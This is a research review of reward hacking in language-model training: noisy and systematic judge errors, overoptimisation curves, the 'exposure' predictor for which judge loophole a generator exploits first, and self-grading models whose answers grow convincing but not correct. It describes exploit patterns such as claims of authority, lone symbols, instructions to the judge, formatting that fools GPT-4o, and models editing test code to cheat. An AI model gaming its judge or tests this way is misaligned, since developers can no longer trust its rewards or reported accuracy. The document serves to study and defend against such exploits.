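When answers must reach a pass mark, a generator gains by making those with an average score below the mark harder to judge. Suppose an answer's average is 1 point below the mark and the noise in its score follows a normal distribution. The answer passes 2.3 percent of the time if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 31 percent of the time if the standard deviation is 2. If the average is already above the mark, the generator gains by making the answer easier to judge, since noise can only make it fail.

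Selection rewards noise too. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the case in which quality and noise are independent and both normally distributed:

expected gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations, or 2.5 points, above the mean. By the formula, half of that is noise, so the winner of best-of-16 is only 1.25 points better than average.

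Best-of-N also favours the answers that the judge scores least reliably. If all 16 answers are equally good, but the noise in the judge's scores is 0.5 for eight of them and 2 for the other eight, the winner comes from the noisier eight about 97 percent of the time. If the developer trains the generator on the winners, it learns to write more answers that the judge scores unreliably.

GRPO aims to maximize average reward, but it rescales rewards within each group. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, point out that because of this rescaling, two answers with equal average rewards may not get equal average advantages. Noise that is redrawn each time the judge scores an answer therefore may not cancel out exactly.

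Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian form of KL-penalised training in which uncertainty about the reward counts as a bonus. If that uncertainty is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the effective reward is the mean plus σ²/(2β). With σ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the bonus is 0.2, which is large for a reward between 0 and 1. To discourage reward hacking, they reverse the bonus's sign to make it a penalty.

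All of this assumes that the judge's noise is new at each call, but a reward model normally gives the same output the same score every time. Its errors may look random in a comparison with human labels, but the error on each output is fixed. Even if the errors average zero over all outputs, the generator can learn to repeat the outputs whose errors are positive.

The remaining way to break calibration requires no wrong verdicts. Suppose the judge accepts all of a generator's answers. Half end with a neat summary and get a confidence of 0.95, and the other half get 0.80. The summary doesn't affect correctness, and 87.5 percent of the answers in each half are right, so the judge's mean confidence of 0.875 is accurate. After training with β = 0.05, 95 percent of the answers have the summary and mean confidence rises to 0.94. Accuracy is still 87.5 percent and the judge still accepts everything,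 so a developer who watches only the verdicts won't notice the change. The expected score described earlier can drift in the same way.

Graded scores keep up this pressure even when there is nothing left to learn about correctness. If all eight answers in a GRPO group are right, correct yes/no verdicts give them the same score, but graded scores still rank them by something other than correctness. In a mathematics experiment in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), 57 percent of the groups had eight right answers or eight wrong ones. The experiment used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so small score differences within those groups stayed small. Standard GRPO would have scaled them up to a standard deviation of one.

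### The overoptimisation curves

Researchers had often seen quality fall under too much optimisation before Gao and colleagues measured the effect carefully. Gao's team optimised GPT-3 generators against small reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The gold score rose and then fell, while the small models' scores kept rising.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

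best-of-N: gold = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a mostly determines how fast quality rises at first, and b how soon it falls. For best-of-N, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from runs with N up to 1,000, then used it to predict a run with N up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality started to fall later.

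These curves also show a loss of calibration. After the runs, Gao and colleagues rescaled each small model's scores to fit the gold model's preferences as closely as possible on a validation set, so a badly chosen scale can't explain the gap that opened during optimisation.

Ordinary noise can't fully explain the gold curve either. Under the formula for quality and noise, the winner is worse than its score suggests, but a higher score still means higher expected quality, so noise would flatten the curve without ever turning it downwards. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped improving the answers.

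Using a larger generator didn't make the problem worse. The 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating from this. They did not expect their models to be capable of deliberately manipulating a judge, and they thought the curves might not hold for models that are.

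Aouad and colleagues later gave a theoretical account of the rising part of the curve. They treat optimisation as picking the best of many random draws with the help of noisy comparisons. If σ is the spread of quality among the draws, K the divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain in quality is at most roughly

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

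Once K exceeds log(pM), further optimisation can't raise this limit, because the comparisons hold no more information about which answers are good. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the limit by only about 12 percent.

### When an imperfect judge is good enough

The errors in these experiments were built into the reward models, so they recurred whenever an output had the right features. Plesner and colleagues studied a different kind of error and got much more encouraging results. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and used the share of unit tests that a program passed as the reward. Each time a prompt came up, they made a new random draw and, with a fixed probability, inverted all the test results for a group of programs. They evaluated the trained generator with the correct test results.

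Without noise, the average score late in training was 0.890. With inversion rates of up to 20 percent, it stayed within 1 percentage point of that. It was about 2 points lower at 30 percent and substantially lower at 40 percent. The evaluation used only 90 problems, so these figures are uncertain. At 20 percent noise, the confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

This much noise did little harm because the training signal still pointed in the right direction on average. Inverting a group's results reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the correct one, so at 20 percent noise the generator gets 60 percent of the signal. Noise applied to individual programs or test results did more damage. At a rate of 10 percent, final scores were 0.863 and 0.852, compared with about 0.88 for noise applied to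 whole groups, though most of these settings had only two runs.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with AI judges that predicted the test results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the generator's best test score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its test score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the scores the judge gave rose. That looks like the pattern Gao and colleagues found. But Plesner and colleagues don't claim to have shown exploitation, because they did only one run per judge, and the judge scored training problems while the tests scored validation problems. They also say that their random inversions don't represent a judge's persistent blind spots, so their positive result covers only errors that the generator can't learn to exploit.

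*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) compares random and systematic errors. A *random* error depends only on whether the answer is correct, so its rate stays constant during training. A *systematic* error depends on what the question or answer contains, so its rate can change as the generator learns to trigger or avoid it.

Suppose a judge gives a reward of 1 for each answer it accepts, and it randomly rejects 30 percent of right answers and accepts 20 percent of wrong ones. Right answers then get an average reward of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2, and no kind of wrong answer does better than another. If the judge instead always accepts wrong answers with a certain feature, those answers get a reward of 1, more than the average for right answers.

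Egashira and colleagues built random and systematic errors into an otherwise perfect judge of arithmetic problems, and trained a Qwen model and an OLMo model against it. Random errors and systematic false negatives slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. When the judge rejected every answer written in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual.

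Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the judge also accepted answers that were close to the right number, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100 percent within about 50 steps, so almost every answer earned the full reward and accuracy stopped improving. When the judge accepted any answer that contained a certain polite opening word, accuracy levelled off too early. When the word was instead one associated with programming, the generator learned to write imitation code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell to almost zero.

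The judge's initial error rate did not predict how badly training would turn out. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong numbers that the judge accepted by allowing errors only above the right answer, or only below it. This judge made fewer mistakes at the start, but training against it went worse, especially for the OLMo model. They suggest that accepting errors on only one side pushed the generator to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

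A review of this research, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), reaches similar conclusions. It adds that systematic errors cause only gradual or limited harm if the generator can't trigger them, and that random errors can also lower the final result when the training budget is fixed and there is a KL penalty. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computation makes up for random errors when training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics. A gap in accuracy remained even after a substantial increase in computation.

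Unit tests can also have systematic errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines tests that cover too little, so wrong programs pass them. These programs look like honest attempts, and they pass the same faulty test each time.

Calibration doesn't always break during training. Agnihotri and Kapoor used a frozen 26-billion-parameter judge, built by their own company, to train the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems. They had calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the judge's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.074, and its mean confidence stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the generator's true accuracy. An ordinary judge built on the same underlying model had an ECE of 0.141, but it was also underconfident throughout. The generator's score on a standard test rose from 72.2 to 76.8 percent,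 compared with 76.9 percent when it was trained with the answer key.

This is one short run with a judge far larger than the generator, so it doesn't show that calibration would survive longer or stronger optimisation. Calibration also depended on the choice of problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on 1,758 problems that the generator mostly failed, the same judge's mean confidence was 28 percent, while 17 percent of the answers were right. Wrong answers earned an average reward of 0.41, including partial credit for correct steps, while right answers earned 0.73. The judge accepted 9 to 10 percent of wrong answers throughout the run, so its overconfidence probably came from the harder problems rather than from the generator learning to exploit it.

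## Which of a judge's errors a generator finds first

A judge usually has many flaws, but a generator in training tends to exploit only one or two of them. *Checking the Checkers* calls a systematic false positive exploitable only if the generator can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce it. Frequency matters because GRPO reinforces only what the generator has written.

### When the more accurate judge is the one that fails

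For mathematics, many developers use a *rule-based verifier*, a program that applies hand-written rules to decide whether an answer matches the reference. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three of them. Nearly every answer the verifiers accepted was correct, but they rejected about 14 percent of correct answers on average, often because the answer was in a different form from the reference, such as degrees instead of radians. They rejected correct answers more often when the generator was stronger.

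A language model can recognise more of these equivalent forms, so Huang and colleagues had one check the answers that the program rejected. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in this role, a 7-billion-parameter generator averaged 57.3 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, up from 55.0 percent with the program alone.

They then fine-tuned the same small judge on about 20,000 examples of correct judging. Among answers that the program had rejected, 73 percent of those the judge accepted were correct, up from 68 percent, and it accepted 62 percent of the correct answers, up from 49 percent. But training a generator against it went worse. After about 450 steps, the generator's rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o, the gold check, gave it falling scores. The generator had started to submit single symbols or long strings of random characters. Its best benchmark average before the collapse was 55.6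 percent, barely better than with the program alone. In a similar experiment on general science questions, the generator's best score was 35.9 percent, slightly below the 36.4 percent it had before training.

Huang and colleagues tested both versions of the judge on 13 kinds of empty or manipulative answer. On average, the fine-tuned version accepted 18.8 percent of them, and the original accepted 12.3 percent. Fine-tuning had improved the judge on ordinary answers but made it worse on abnormal ones, which a normal accuracy test doesn't include.

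Part of this difference may come from the prompt, because the fine-tuned judge saw the question and the original didn't. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from their 72-billion-parameter judge's prompt, its false-positive rate on content-free replies fell from 88 percent to zero on school mathematics, but only from 62 to 50 percent on general reasoning. A developer who wants to know what a judge will accept in training therefore has to test it with the prompt used in training.

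Whether a judge explains its verdict may also matter. xVerify-3B, which gives no explanation, accepted only 0.4 percent of the manipulative answers. When Huang and colleagues trained a generator against it, the rewards it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. They suggest that a misleading answer can steer the explanation a judge writes before its verdict. Zhao and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. Adding explanations and a majority vote over five replies raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's false-positive rate from 13 to 40 percent, but lowered a 72-billion-parameter judge's from 67 to 51 percent.

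The original small judge accepted 24 percent of the answers that consisted of a symbol, yet the generator never exploited the judge. Huang and colleagues guessed that their generator wasn't strong enough to find the flaw.

### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a simpler explanation. Besides the judge's false-positive rate for each pattern, they measured the starting generator's *propensity*, which is how often it writes the pattern. The product of these two rates is the pattern's *exposure*. Multiplied by the number of outputs in a training step, it gives the number of times per step that training can be expected to reward the pattern:

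exposure per step = outputs per step × propensity × false-positive rate

Each training step in their experiments had 256 outputs, 8 for each of 32 prompts. In one run, the generator claimed special authority for its answer in 2.13 percent of outputs, and the judge accepted this 61 percent of the time, which gives 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3 rewarded outputs per step. The generator also wrote empty explanations of why its answer was correct. The judge accepted these 90 percent of the time, but they made up only 0.59 percent of outputs, which gives 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4 rewarded outputs per step. The generator exploited the claims of authority first, even though the judge accepted the empty explanations more often.

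### Testing the prediction

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge compared each answer with a reference, and its verdict was the only reward. They used no KL penalty. The gold check was a program hidden from the generator, and its results matched a human check on 195 of 200 outputs.

They studied 14 families of patterns, 13 from Huang and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues. These included lone symbols, random characters, bare claims of correctness, instructions to the judge, and openings with no solution after them. They measured false-positive rates by submitting an example from each family as the answer to 471 problems. They measured propensity by sampling 4,000 outputs from the starting generator, about 5 percent of the number in a training run.

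The original generator wrote these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 outputs, so their exposure would have been below 0.03 per step even if a judge had accepted every one. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted them before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the generator on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent of the examples, and the amounts rotated across three versions of the generator. This let them vary a pattern's propensity while the judge's weakness to it stayed the same.

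The 36 main runs used seven judges. Four core judges were each used in six runs, three on hard problems and three on easy ones. Three more judges were used in a total of nine runs on hard problems, to test whether the results carried over. The remaining three runs had no planted patterns. Lyu and colleagues measured the share of outputs that used a pattern and passed the judge despite being wrong. They counted the pattern as exploited once this share had risen by 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

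Generators exploited the judge in 12 runs. The table shows how often the pattern with the highest score was exploited first. It also shows the *AUROC* on the 24 core runs. This is the chance that a score ranks a random exploited pattern above a random unexploited one, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Score | Right about the first pattern | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
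| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's inaccuracy on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

The false-positive rate has a high AUROC partly because many of the patterns were almost never accepted by the judges and are easy to rule out. The rate was much less useful for choosing among the patterns that a judge did accept. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

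The last row is below 0.5 because exploitation was, if anything, more common with the more accurate judges. The core judges included the small judge that Huang and colleagues had used and its fine-tuned version. On hard problems, the generator exploited the fine-tuned version in all three runs and the original in only one, although the fine-tuned version was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9 against 93.3 percent). The original's highest exposure was large enough for exploitation only in the run where the generator exploited it. Huang and colleagues trained a much larger generator than this one, so weakness probably doesn't explain why theirs did not exploit the original judge.

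Exposure also predicted when exploitation would start. The starting step was roughly 280 divided by the exposure, so the generator began exploiting a pattern with an exposure of 2 near step 140 and one with an exposure of 4 near step 70. In the 300-step main runs, the generator never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

The 12 runs with exploitation started from only three versions of the generator, so they provide fewer than 12 independent tests. The effect of planting more examples was also uncertain. In the core runs, the generator exploited none of the patterns planted at 0.3 percent, two at 1.2 percent and seven at 4.0 percent, but the trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

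### Runs with two planted patterns

In the main runs, planted examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, far more than a developer would include by accident. Lyu and colleagues therefore did six more runs with only two patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the data. In each pair, the generator wrote one pattern more often and the judge accepted the other more often. The researchers recorded their predictions before training.

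| Judge | Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | **Claim of authority** | 2.1–2.2% | 61% | 3.3–3.4 |
| | Empty explanation | 0.4–0.6% | 90% | 0.9–1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | **Lone symbol** | 2.5–2.6% | 69% | 4.3–4.6 |
| | Opening with no solution | 0.6–0.7% | 86% | 1.2–1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | **Empty explanation** | 1.4–1.6% | 90% | 3.2–3.7 |
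| | Imitation system message | 1.9–2.0% | 30% | 1.4–1.6 |

In both runs for each pair, the generator first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure, shown in bold. Ranking the patterns by false-positive rate would have predicted the wrong one for the first two pairs, and ranking them by propensity would have done so for the third. In every run, exploitation started within the predicted range of steps but earlier than the central estimate.

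Lyu and colleagues chose pairs with a clear gap in exposure. They dropped another pair because the measurements couldn't reliably show which pattern led. So the six correct predictions don't show how well exposure separates patterns when the gap is small.

### Why hard prompts matter

All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems, which the original generator solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it solved five to seven times, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 didn't become common.

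GRPO's advantages explain much of this. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of the eight outputs in a group. With rewards of 1 and 0, an accepted output is 1 − q above the group's average, and its advantage is:

advantage = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

The 7 and 8 come from the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of outputs.

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20 percent of outputs on hard problems and 65 percent on easy ones. An accepted output therefore had an advantage of about 1.9 on a hard problem and 0.7 on an easy one. A successful exploit gains a smaller advantage when most answers in its group are correct, because those answers are accepted too.

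Rejections also affect training. A rejected output has an advantage of −√(7q / (8(1 − q))), which is about −0.5 on hard problems and −1.3 on easy ones. If a judge accepts a pattern 61 percent of the time, the pattern's average advantage on hard problems is 0.61 × 1.87 − 0.39 × 0.47 = 0.96. On easy problems, it is 0.61 × 0.69 − 0.39 × 1.27 = −0.08, so training makes the pattern slightly rarer even though the judge accepts it more often than not.

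Training generally reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the generator's average output. A score that combines this average advantage with propensity had an AUROC of 0.993 on the core runs, mainly because it ranked patterns on easy problems lower.

Without the division by the standard deviation, an accepted output's advantage would be 1 − q, which is still larger on hard problems (0.8) than on easy ones (0.35). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* shows that the division gives more weight to both the hardest and the easiest prompts relative to those of medium difficulty. Hard prompts favour exploits mainly because the generator has few correct answers to compete with them.

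The hard and easy problems also came from two datasets in different proportions. The gap in acceptance rates persisted when Lyu and colleagues looked at one dataset alone, but they didn't train on either dataset alone.

### Blocking one pattern, and later takeovers

A developer who finds that a judge wrongly accepts a pattern might add a rule that rejects it. Lyu and colleagues tested this fix by repeating four runs with one pattern blocked. In two runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the generator exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the generator had exploited first, and it exploited another pattern only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

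Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern the generator found in three of these four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In the fourth run, exposure predicted imitation system messages. The judge accepted 30 percent of these, compared with 26 percent of the starting generator's outputs, so using them gave the generator almost no advantage.

Exposure doesn't predict which pattern will dominate later. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the second pattern began to spread rapidly 10 to 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. At the start, the judge accepted about 21 percent of outputs. Both patterns were accepted more often than that, so both could grow, and the one with more rewarded outputs grew faster. Once that pattern filled most groups, the average acceptance rate rose towards the pattern's rate of 61 or 69 percent. Then only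 a pattern that the judge accepted even more often could gain. In another run such a pattern existed, but the generator had stopped writing it, so the first pattern remained dominant.

### Patterns too rare to take off

Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation in their unseeded runs, so their results don't show that a 1.5-billion-parameter generator would find these flaws without help. Their method also covers only patterns the developer has thought to test, and a larger generator may find others.

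Newer judges may have fewer exploitable errors, though not consistently. Qwen3.8-27B accepted one kind of content-free opening on 1.5 percent of problems, a single-word verdict on 0.4 percent, and nothing else. Even with planting, no pattern would have had an exposure above 0.17, so Lyu and colleagues didn't train a generator against it. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, also released in 2026, rejected almost everything but accepted one symbol on 85 percent of problems. The generator exploited that symbol when its propensity to produce it was high enough.

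Ordinary fine-tuning data can give a model a tendency to cheat that it lacked. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and let them change the code that tested their solutions. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2 percent of which passed by cheating. During later reinforcement learning, two models that hadn't learned to cheat before did so in 80 to 90 percent of outputs at their peak, though Llama 3.1 8B still didn't cheat.

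Khalifa and colleagues followed the common practice of keeping only solutions that passed the test. This filter removes failed attempts at cheating and keeps successful ones. A developer who filters data with the same judge that later gives the reward can therefore make the generator more likely to cheat in the ways that judge accepts. In a further experiment with small models and a fixed amount of data, a higher share of cheating examples led to earlier cheating.

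EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes similar difficulty in producing exploits through reinforcement learning, in an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. EleutherAI suspects that the Qwen 3 models it used don't readily generalize cheating from one problem to another. Exposure omits this factor because it counts how often training rewards a pattern, but not how much each reward affects behavior on other prompts.

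### How training choices change the timing

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) argues that developers should treat reward hacking as a problem of training dynamics as well as of badly specified rewards. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides evidence for this from 325 runs on coding problems with a known loophole. It measured the first step at which at least half the outputs exploited the loophole.

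A generator that exploited the loophole more often at the start sometimes reached this point later. The learning rate, the order of prompts and the number of outputs per prompt all changed the timing. Lyu and colleagues compared patterns under a single set of training choices, so this doesn't contradict them, but it means an exposure threshold such as 1.92 may not apply to another setup.

Exploitation began earlier when the generator produced more outputs per prompt, as expected, because a rare pattern then had more chances to appear. It also began earlier when training moved from easy prompts to hard ones than it did with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order groups the hard prompts late in training, when correct answers are too rare to compete much with an exploit the generator has already found.

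One of their results fits exposure less well. In one environment, a program could earn the full reward by passing only the example tests shown in the prompt. At first, most programs that did so were ordinary failed attempts, and few had the expected answers written directly into the code. Yet programs with the answers written in came to dominate, probably because copying the expected answers works on many problems, while a failed attempt passes because of the details of one.

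Deng and colleagues built a simulator that includes this spread between prompts. For each prompt, it tracks the probabilities of a correct output, an exploit and anything else, and it learns from past runs how a reward on one prompt changes those probabilities on the others. They fitted it to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the timing for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training setups. The median prediction was off by 11 percent on average. Estimates from five real runs of each setup were off by 24 percent, because timing varies a lot between runs.

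They also used the simulator to choose four prompt orders. In real training, these delayed exploitation by an average of 97 percent compared with four standard orders. The loophole was still there, so choosing a better order only gives a developer more time. The simulator also needs earlier runs on the same prompts and a reliable way to detect the exploit.

### An exploit that nobody planted

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an exploit that appeared by accident while Su was training four models, each with four mixtures of rewards, to improve their reasoning and teach them when not to answer. In one of the 16 runs, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and GPT-4o compared its answers with the reference answers. For about 400 steps, GPT-4o marked roughly 5 percent of Qwen3-4B's answers correct on SimpleQA, a separate set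 of factual questions. Over the next few hundred steps, that share rose to about 95 percent.

The model hadn't learned the facts. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3 percent of the model's answers correct, but only 6.7 percent contained the reference answer. Su doesn't explain why the figure for this sample is so much lower than the 95 percent on the training curve. On HotpotQA, the figures were 50.7 and 16.0 percent.

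The model had changed its style, writing longer answers with headings, bullet points, bold text and sections of invented context. GPT-4o's errors were also consistent, so repeated judging couldn't reveal them. When Su had GPT-4o grade the same answers five times, it gave 95 to 97 percent of them the same grade every time.

Su then asked GPT-4o to reformat answers from several models without changing their content, and graded them again. Scores for models that hadn't learned the exploit rose by 7 to 13 percentage points. The exploiting model's score fell by 4 points on HotpotQA but rose by 10 on SimpleQA, which weakens Su's claim that this model had already found the style the judge scores highest. When a stronger model did the reformatting, the exploiting model's scores fell slightly on both datasets and the others rose by 12 to 17 points. Su doesn't report whether the reformatted answers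 contained the reference answer more often, so the reformatting may also have corrected some of them.

Headings and bullet points are common in ordinary answers, unlike the lone symbols that Lyu and colleagues had to plant. Models from the other runs used headings in up to 22 percent of their HotpotQA answers, compared with 59 percent for the exploiting model. A generator therefore has a high propensity to use such a style from the start, even if the judge favours it only slightly.

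Growth can be steady even during a long flat period. Suppose a successful combination of features starts in one output out of 10,000 and its odds double every 40 steps. It stays below 5 percent of outputs for about 360 steps, then reaches 95 percent about 340 steps later. Su didn't measure this growth, so the numbers are only an illustration, but they show why a developer can't take several hundred steps with little visible change as evidence that a judge is safe.

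Su later replaced GPT-4o's long grading instructions with a five-line prompt and saw no more reward hacking in many further runs. The change may have helped, but the problem had appeared in only one run out of 16. If every new run had the same 1-in-16 chance, there would be a 28 percent chance of seeing no reward hacking in 20 runs, even if the judge hadn't improved. It would take 47 clean runs to bring that chance below 5 percent, and Su doesn't say how many runs there were.

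## Self-training that makes wrong answers more convincing

GPT-4o accepted wrong answers in Su's experiment even though it had the correct ones to compare them with. Many tasks have no answer key, and for these a developer can let a model grade itself. The model writes answers, judges them and trains on its own verdicts. This method assumes that the model's verdict on an answer depends on whether the answer is correct.

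In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou (2026) trained a model on its own verdicts about school mathematics. The share of its own answers that the model accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed at 20 percent.

### A hidden check on a self-grading model

In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, was both the generator and the judge. It generated four answers to each of 128 questions from GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems. The judge received the question, the final answer and the working, but no reference answer. Its prompt instructed it to be strict, solve the problem independently and ignore any instructions inside the answer. It scored each answer from 0 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as acceptance.

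Zhou then paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question and used DPO to train the generator to prefer the accepted ones. Each run had two rounds, with 128 questions per round. At the start, the judge accepted 72 percent of answers, but only 20 percent of all answers were correct, so at least 52 of every 72 accepted answers were wrong. Training therefore probably reinforced wrong answers more often than right ones.

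The gold check was a program that compared each final answer with the answer key on 1,319 separate test questions. The key never appeared in a prompt and never affected the reward. GSM8K answers are whole numbers, so it is usually clear whether an answer matches. Zhou calls this design a *hidden-anchor audit*.

As a control, Zhou used the exact-match check instead of the judge's verdict as the training reward. Accuracy then rose by 3 percentage points, and the judge's acceptance rate didn't inflate. The inflation therefore came from training on the judge's verdicts rather than from DPO itself.

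The control also shows that the generator had little room to become more accurate. Zhou had turned off the model's reasoning mode and told it to return only a final answer and a short trace of its working. But the same model solved 93 percent of the problems when Zhou later had it work them out as a judge. With so little room to improve, the generator could learn little from a judge except how to be more convincing, which makes the main experiment close to a worst case.

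In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) let their generator write out its reasoning, and self-grading worked much better at first. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, rewarding it with the log probability that the same model would answer yes when asked whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, almost the same as with the answer key. But this room for improvement only delayed the problem. When they continued training far beyond that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, and the generator had begun to fill its answers with empty assurances and repetitions of the final result.

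Zhou's result also varied between runs. With Gemma-3-12B as generator and judge, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in three of five runs and fell slightly in the other two. Accuracy didn't change significantly in any run. In the three runs with inflated acceptance, the false-positive rate rose from 54 percent to between 75 and 82 percent, and the share of answers that hit the length limit rose from 14 percent to at least 40 percent. In the other two, false positives didn't rise and length grew much less. Five runs give only a rough idea of how common inflation is.

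### Persuasive answers or a lenient judge

A model that grades itself can also raise its reward by becoming a more lenient judge. The same parameters generate both the answers and the verdicts, so an update that makes a "yes" verdict more likely increases the reward even if the answers stay the same.

In *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote a fixed checklist for each instruction before training began. The model in training then answered the instruction and judged whether its own answer met each item. After 400 steps without safeguards, its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions that a program can check, had fallen from 73.9 to 55.1 percent, while the measured reward had improved. Dash, Clavier and colleagues call this *always-yes collapse*. They reduced it by also training the model on correctly labelled verdicts and by penalising a general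 increase in acceptances.

The generator's wrong answers also became more convincing to judges outside the training loop, so a lenient judge can't be the whole explanation for Zhou's result. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48 percent of the wrong answers before training and 57 percent afterwards, while Gemma-3-12B's acceptance rate rose from 76 to 92 percent. Nobody had trained these judges on the generator's answers, so the answers themselves must have changed. Qwen3-14B, a larger judge from the generator's own family, still accepted 77 percent of the wrong answers.

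Zhou also counted 255 cases in which Qwen, Llama and Gemma all accepted the answer given after training but had not all accepted the one given before. In 117 of these cases, none of the three had accepted the earlier answer, so training did more than collect errors that the judges already shared.

Training with a different judge reduced the problem but didn't solve it. When the Qwen generator was trained on Llama's verdicts, acceptance still exceeded accuracy by 40 percentage points on average.

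### The judge–truth gap

The *judge–truth gap* is the judge's acceptance rate minus the generator's accuracy. Let a be accuracy, FPR the judge's false-positive rate, and FNR its *false-negative rate*, the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a × (1 − FNR) of all answers correctly and (1 − a) × FPR wrongly. Adding these and subtracting a gives:

gap = (1 − a) × FPR − a × FNR

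The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer, so that FPR is 1 and FNR is 0. It then equals 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong.

In Zhou's main experiment, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy grew from 0.72 − 0.20 = 0.52 to 0.94 − 0.20 = 0.74, out of a maximum of 0.80. After training, the judge accepted correct answers only 6 percentage points more often than wrong ones. That difference and the acceptance rate of 0.94 imply a false-positive rate of about 0.93 and a false-negative rate of about 0.01. With these rates, the formula gives the same gap, as it should, of 0.8 × 0.93 − 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.74.

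No experiment can exceed the ceiling, because it follows from the definitions, but experiments can measure how close training comes to it. Zhou repeated the experiment with four sizes of Qwen3, using a slightly easier set of 128 test questions. The table shows averages over three runs. Accuracy and acceptance are in percent, and the gap and its ceiling are in percentage points.

| Model size | Accuracy after training | Acceptance after training | Gap | Ceiling |
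|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 15.9 | 79.4 | 63.5 | 84.1 |
| 4 billion | 29.9 | 90.9 | 61.0 | 70.1 |
| 8 billion | 33.1 | 95.1 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| 14 billion | 39.1 | 92.2 | 53.1 | 60.9 |

The three larger models reached about 90 percent of the ceiling. The 14-billion-parameter model had the smallest gap, mainly because it made fewer mistakes. It was hardly better at judging its own answers than the 4-billion-parameter model.

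Self-training is less risky when the generator is already accurate. If 95 percent of answers are correct, even a judge that accepts everything overstates accuracy by only 5 percentage points. There are also fewer wrong answers for training to reinforce. The risk is therefore greatest on hard questions, where Lyu and colleagues also found exploitation.

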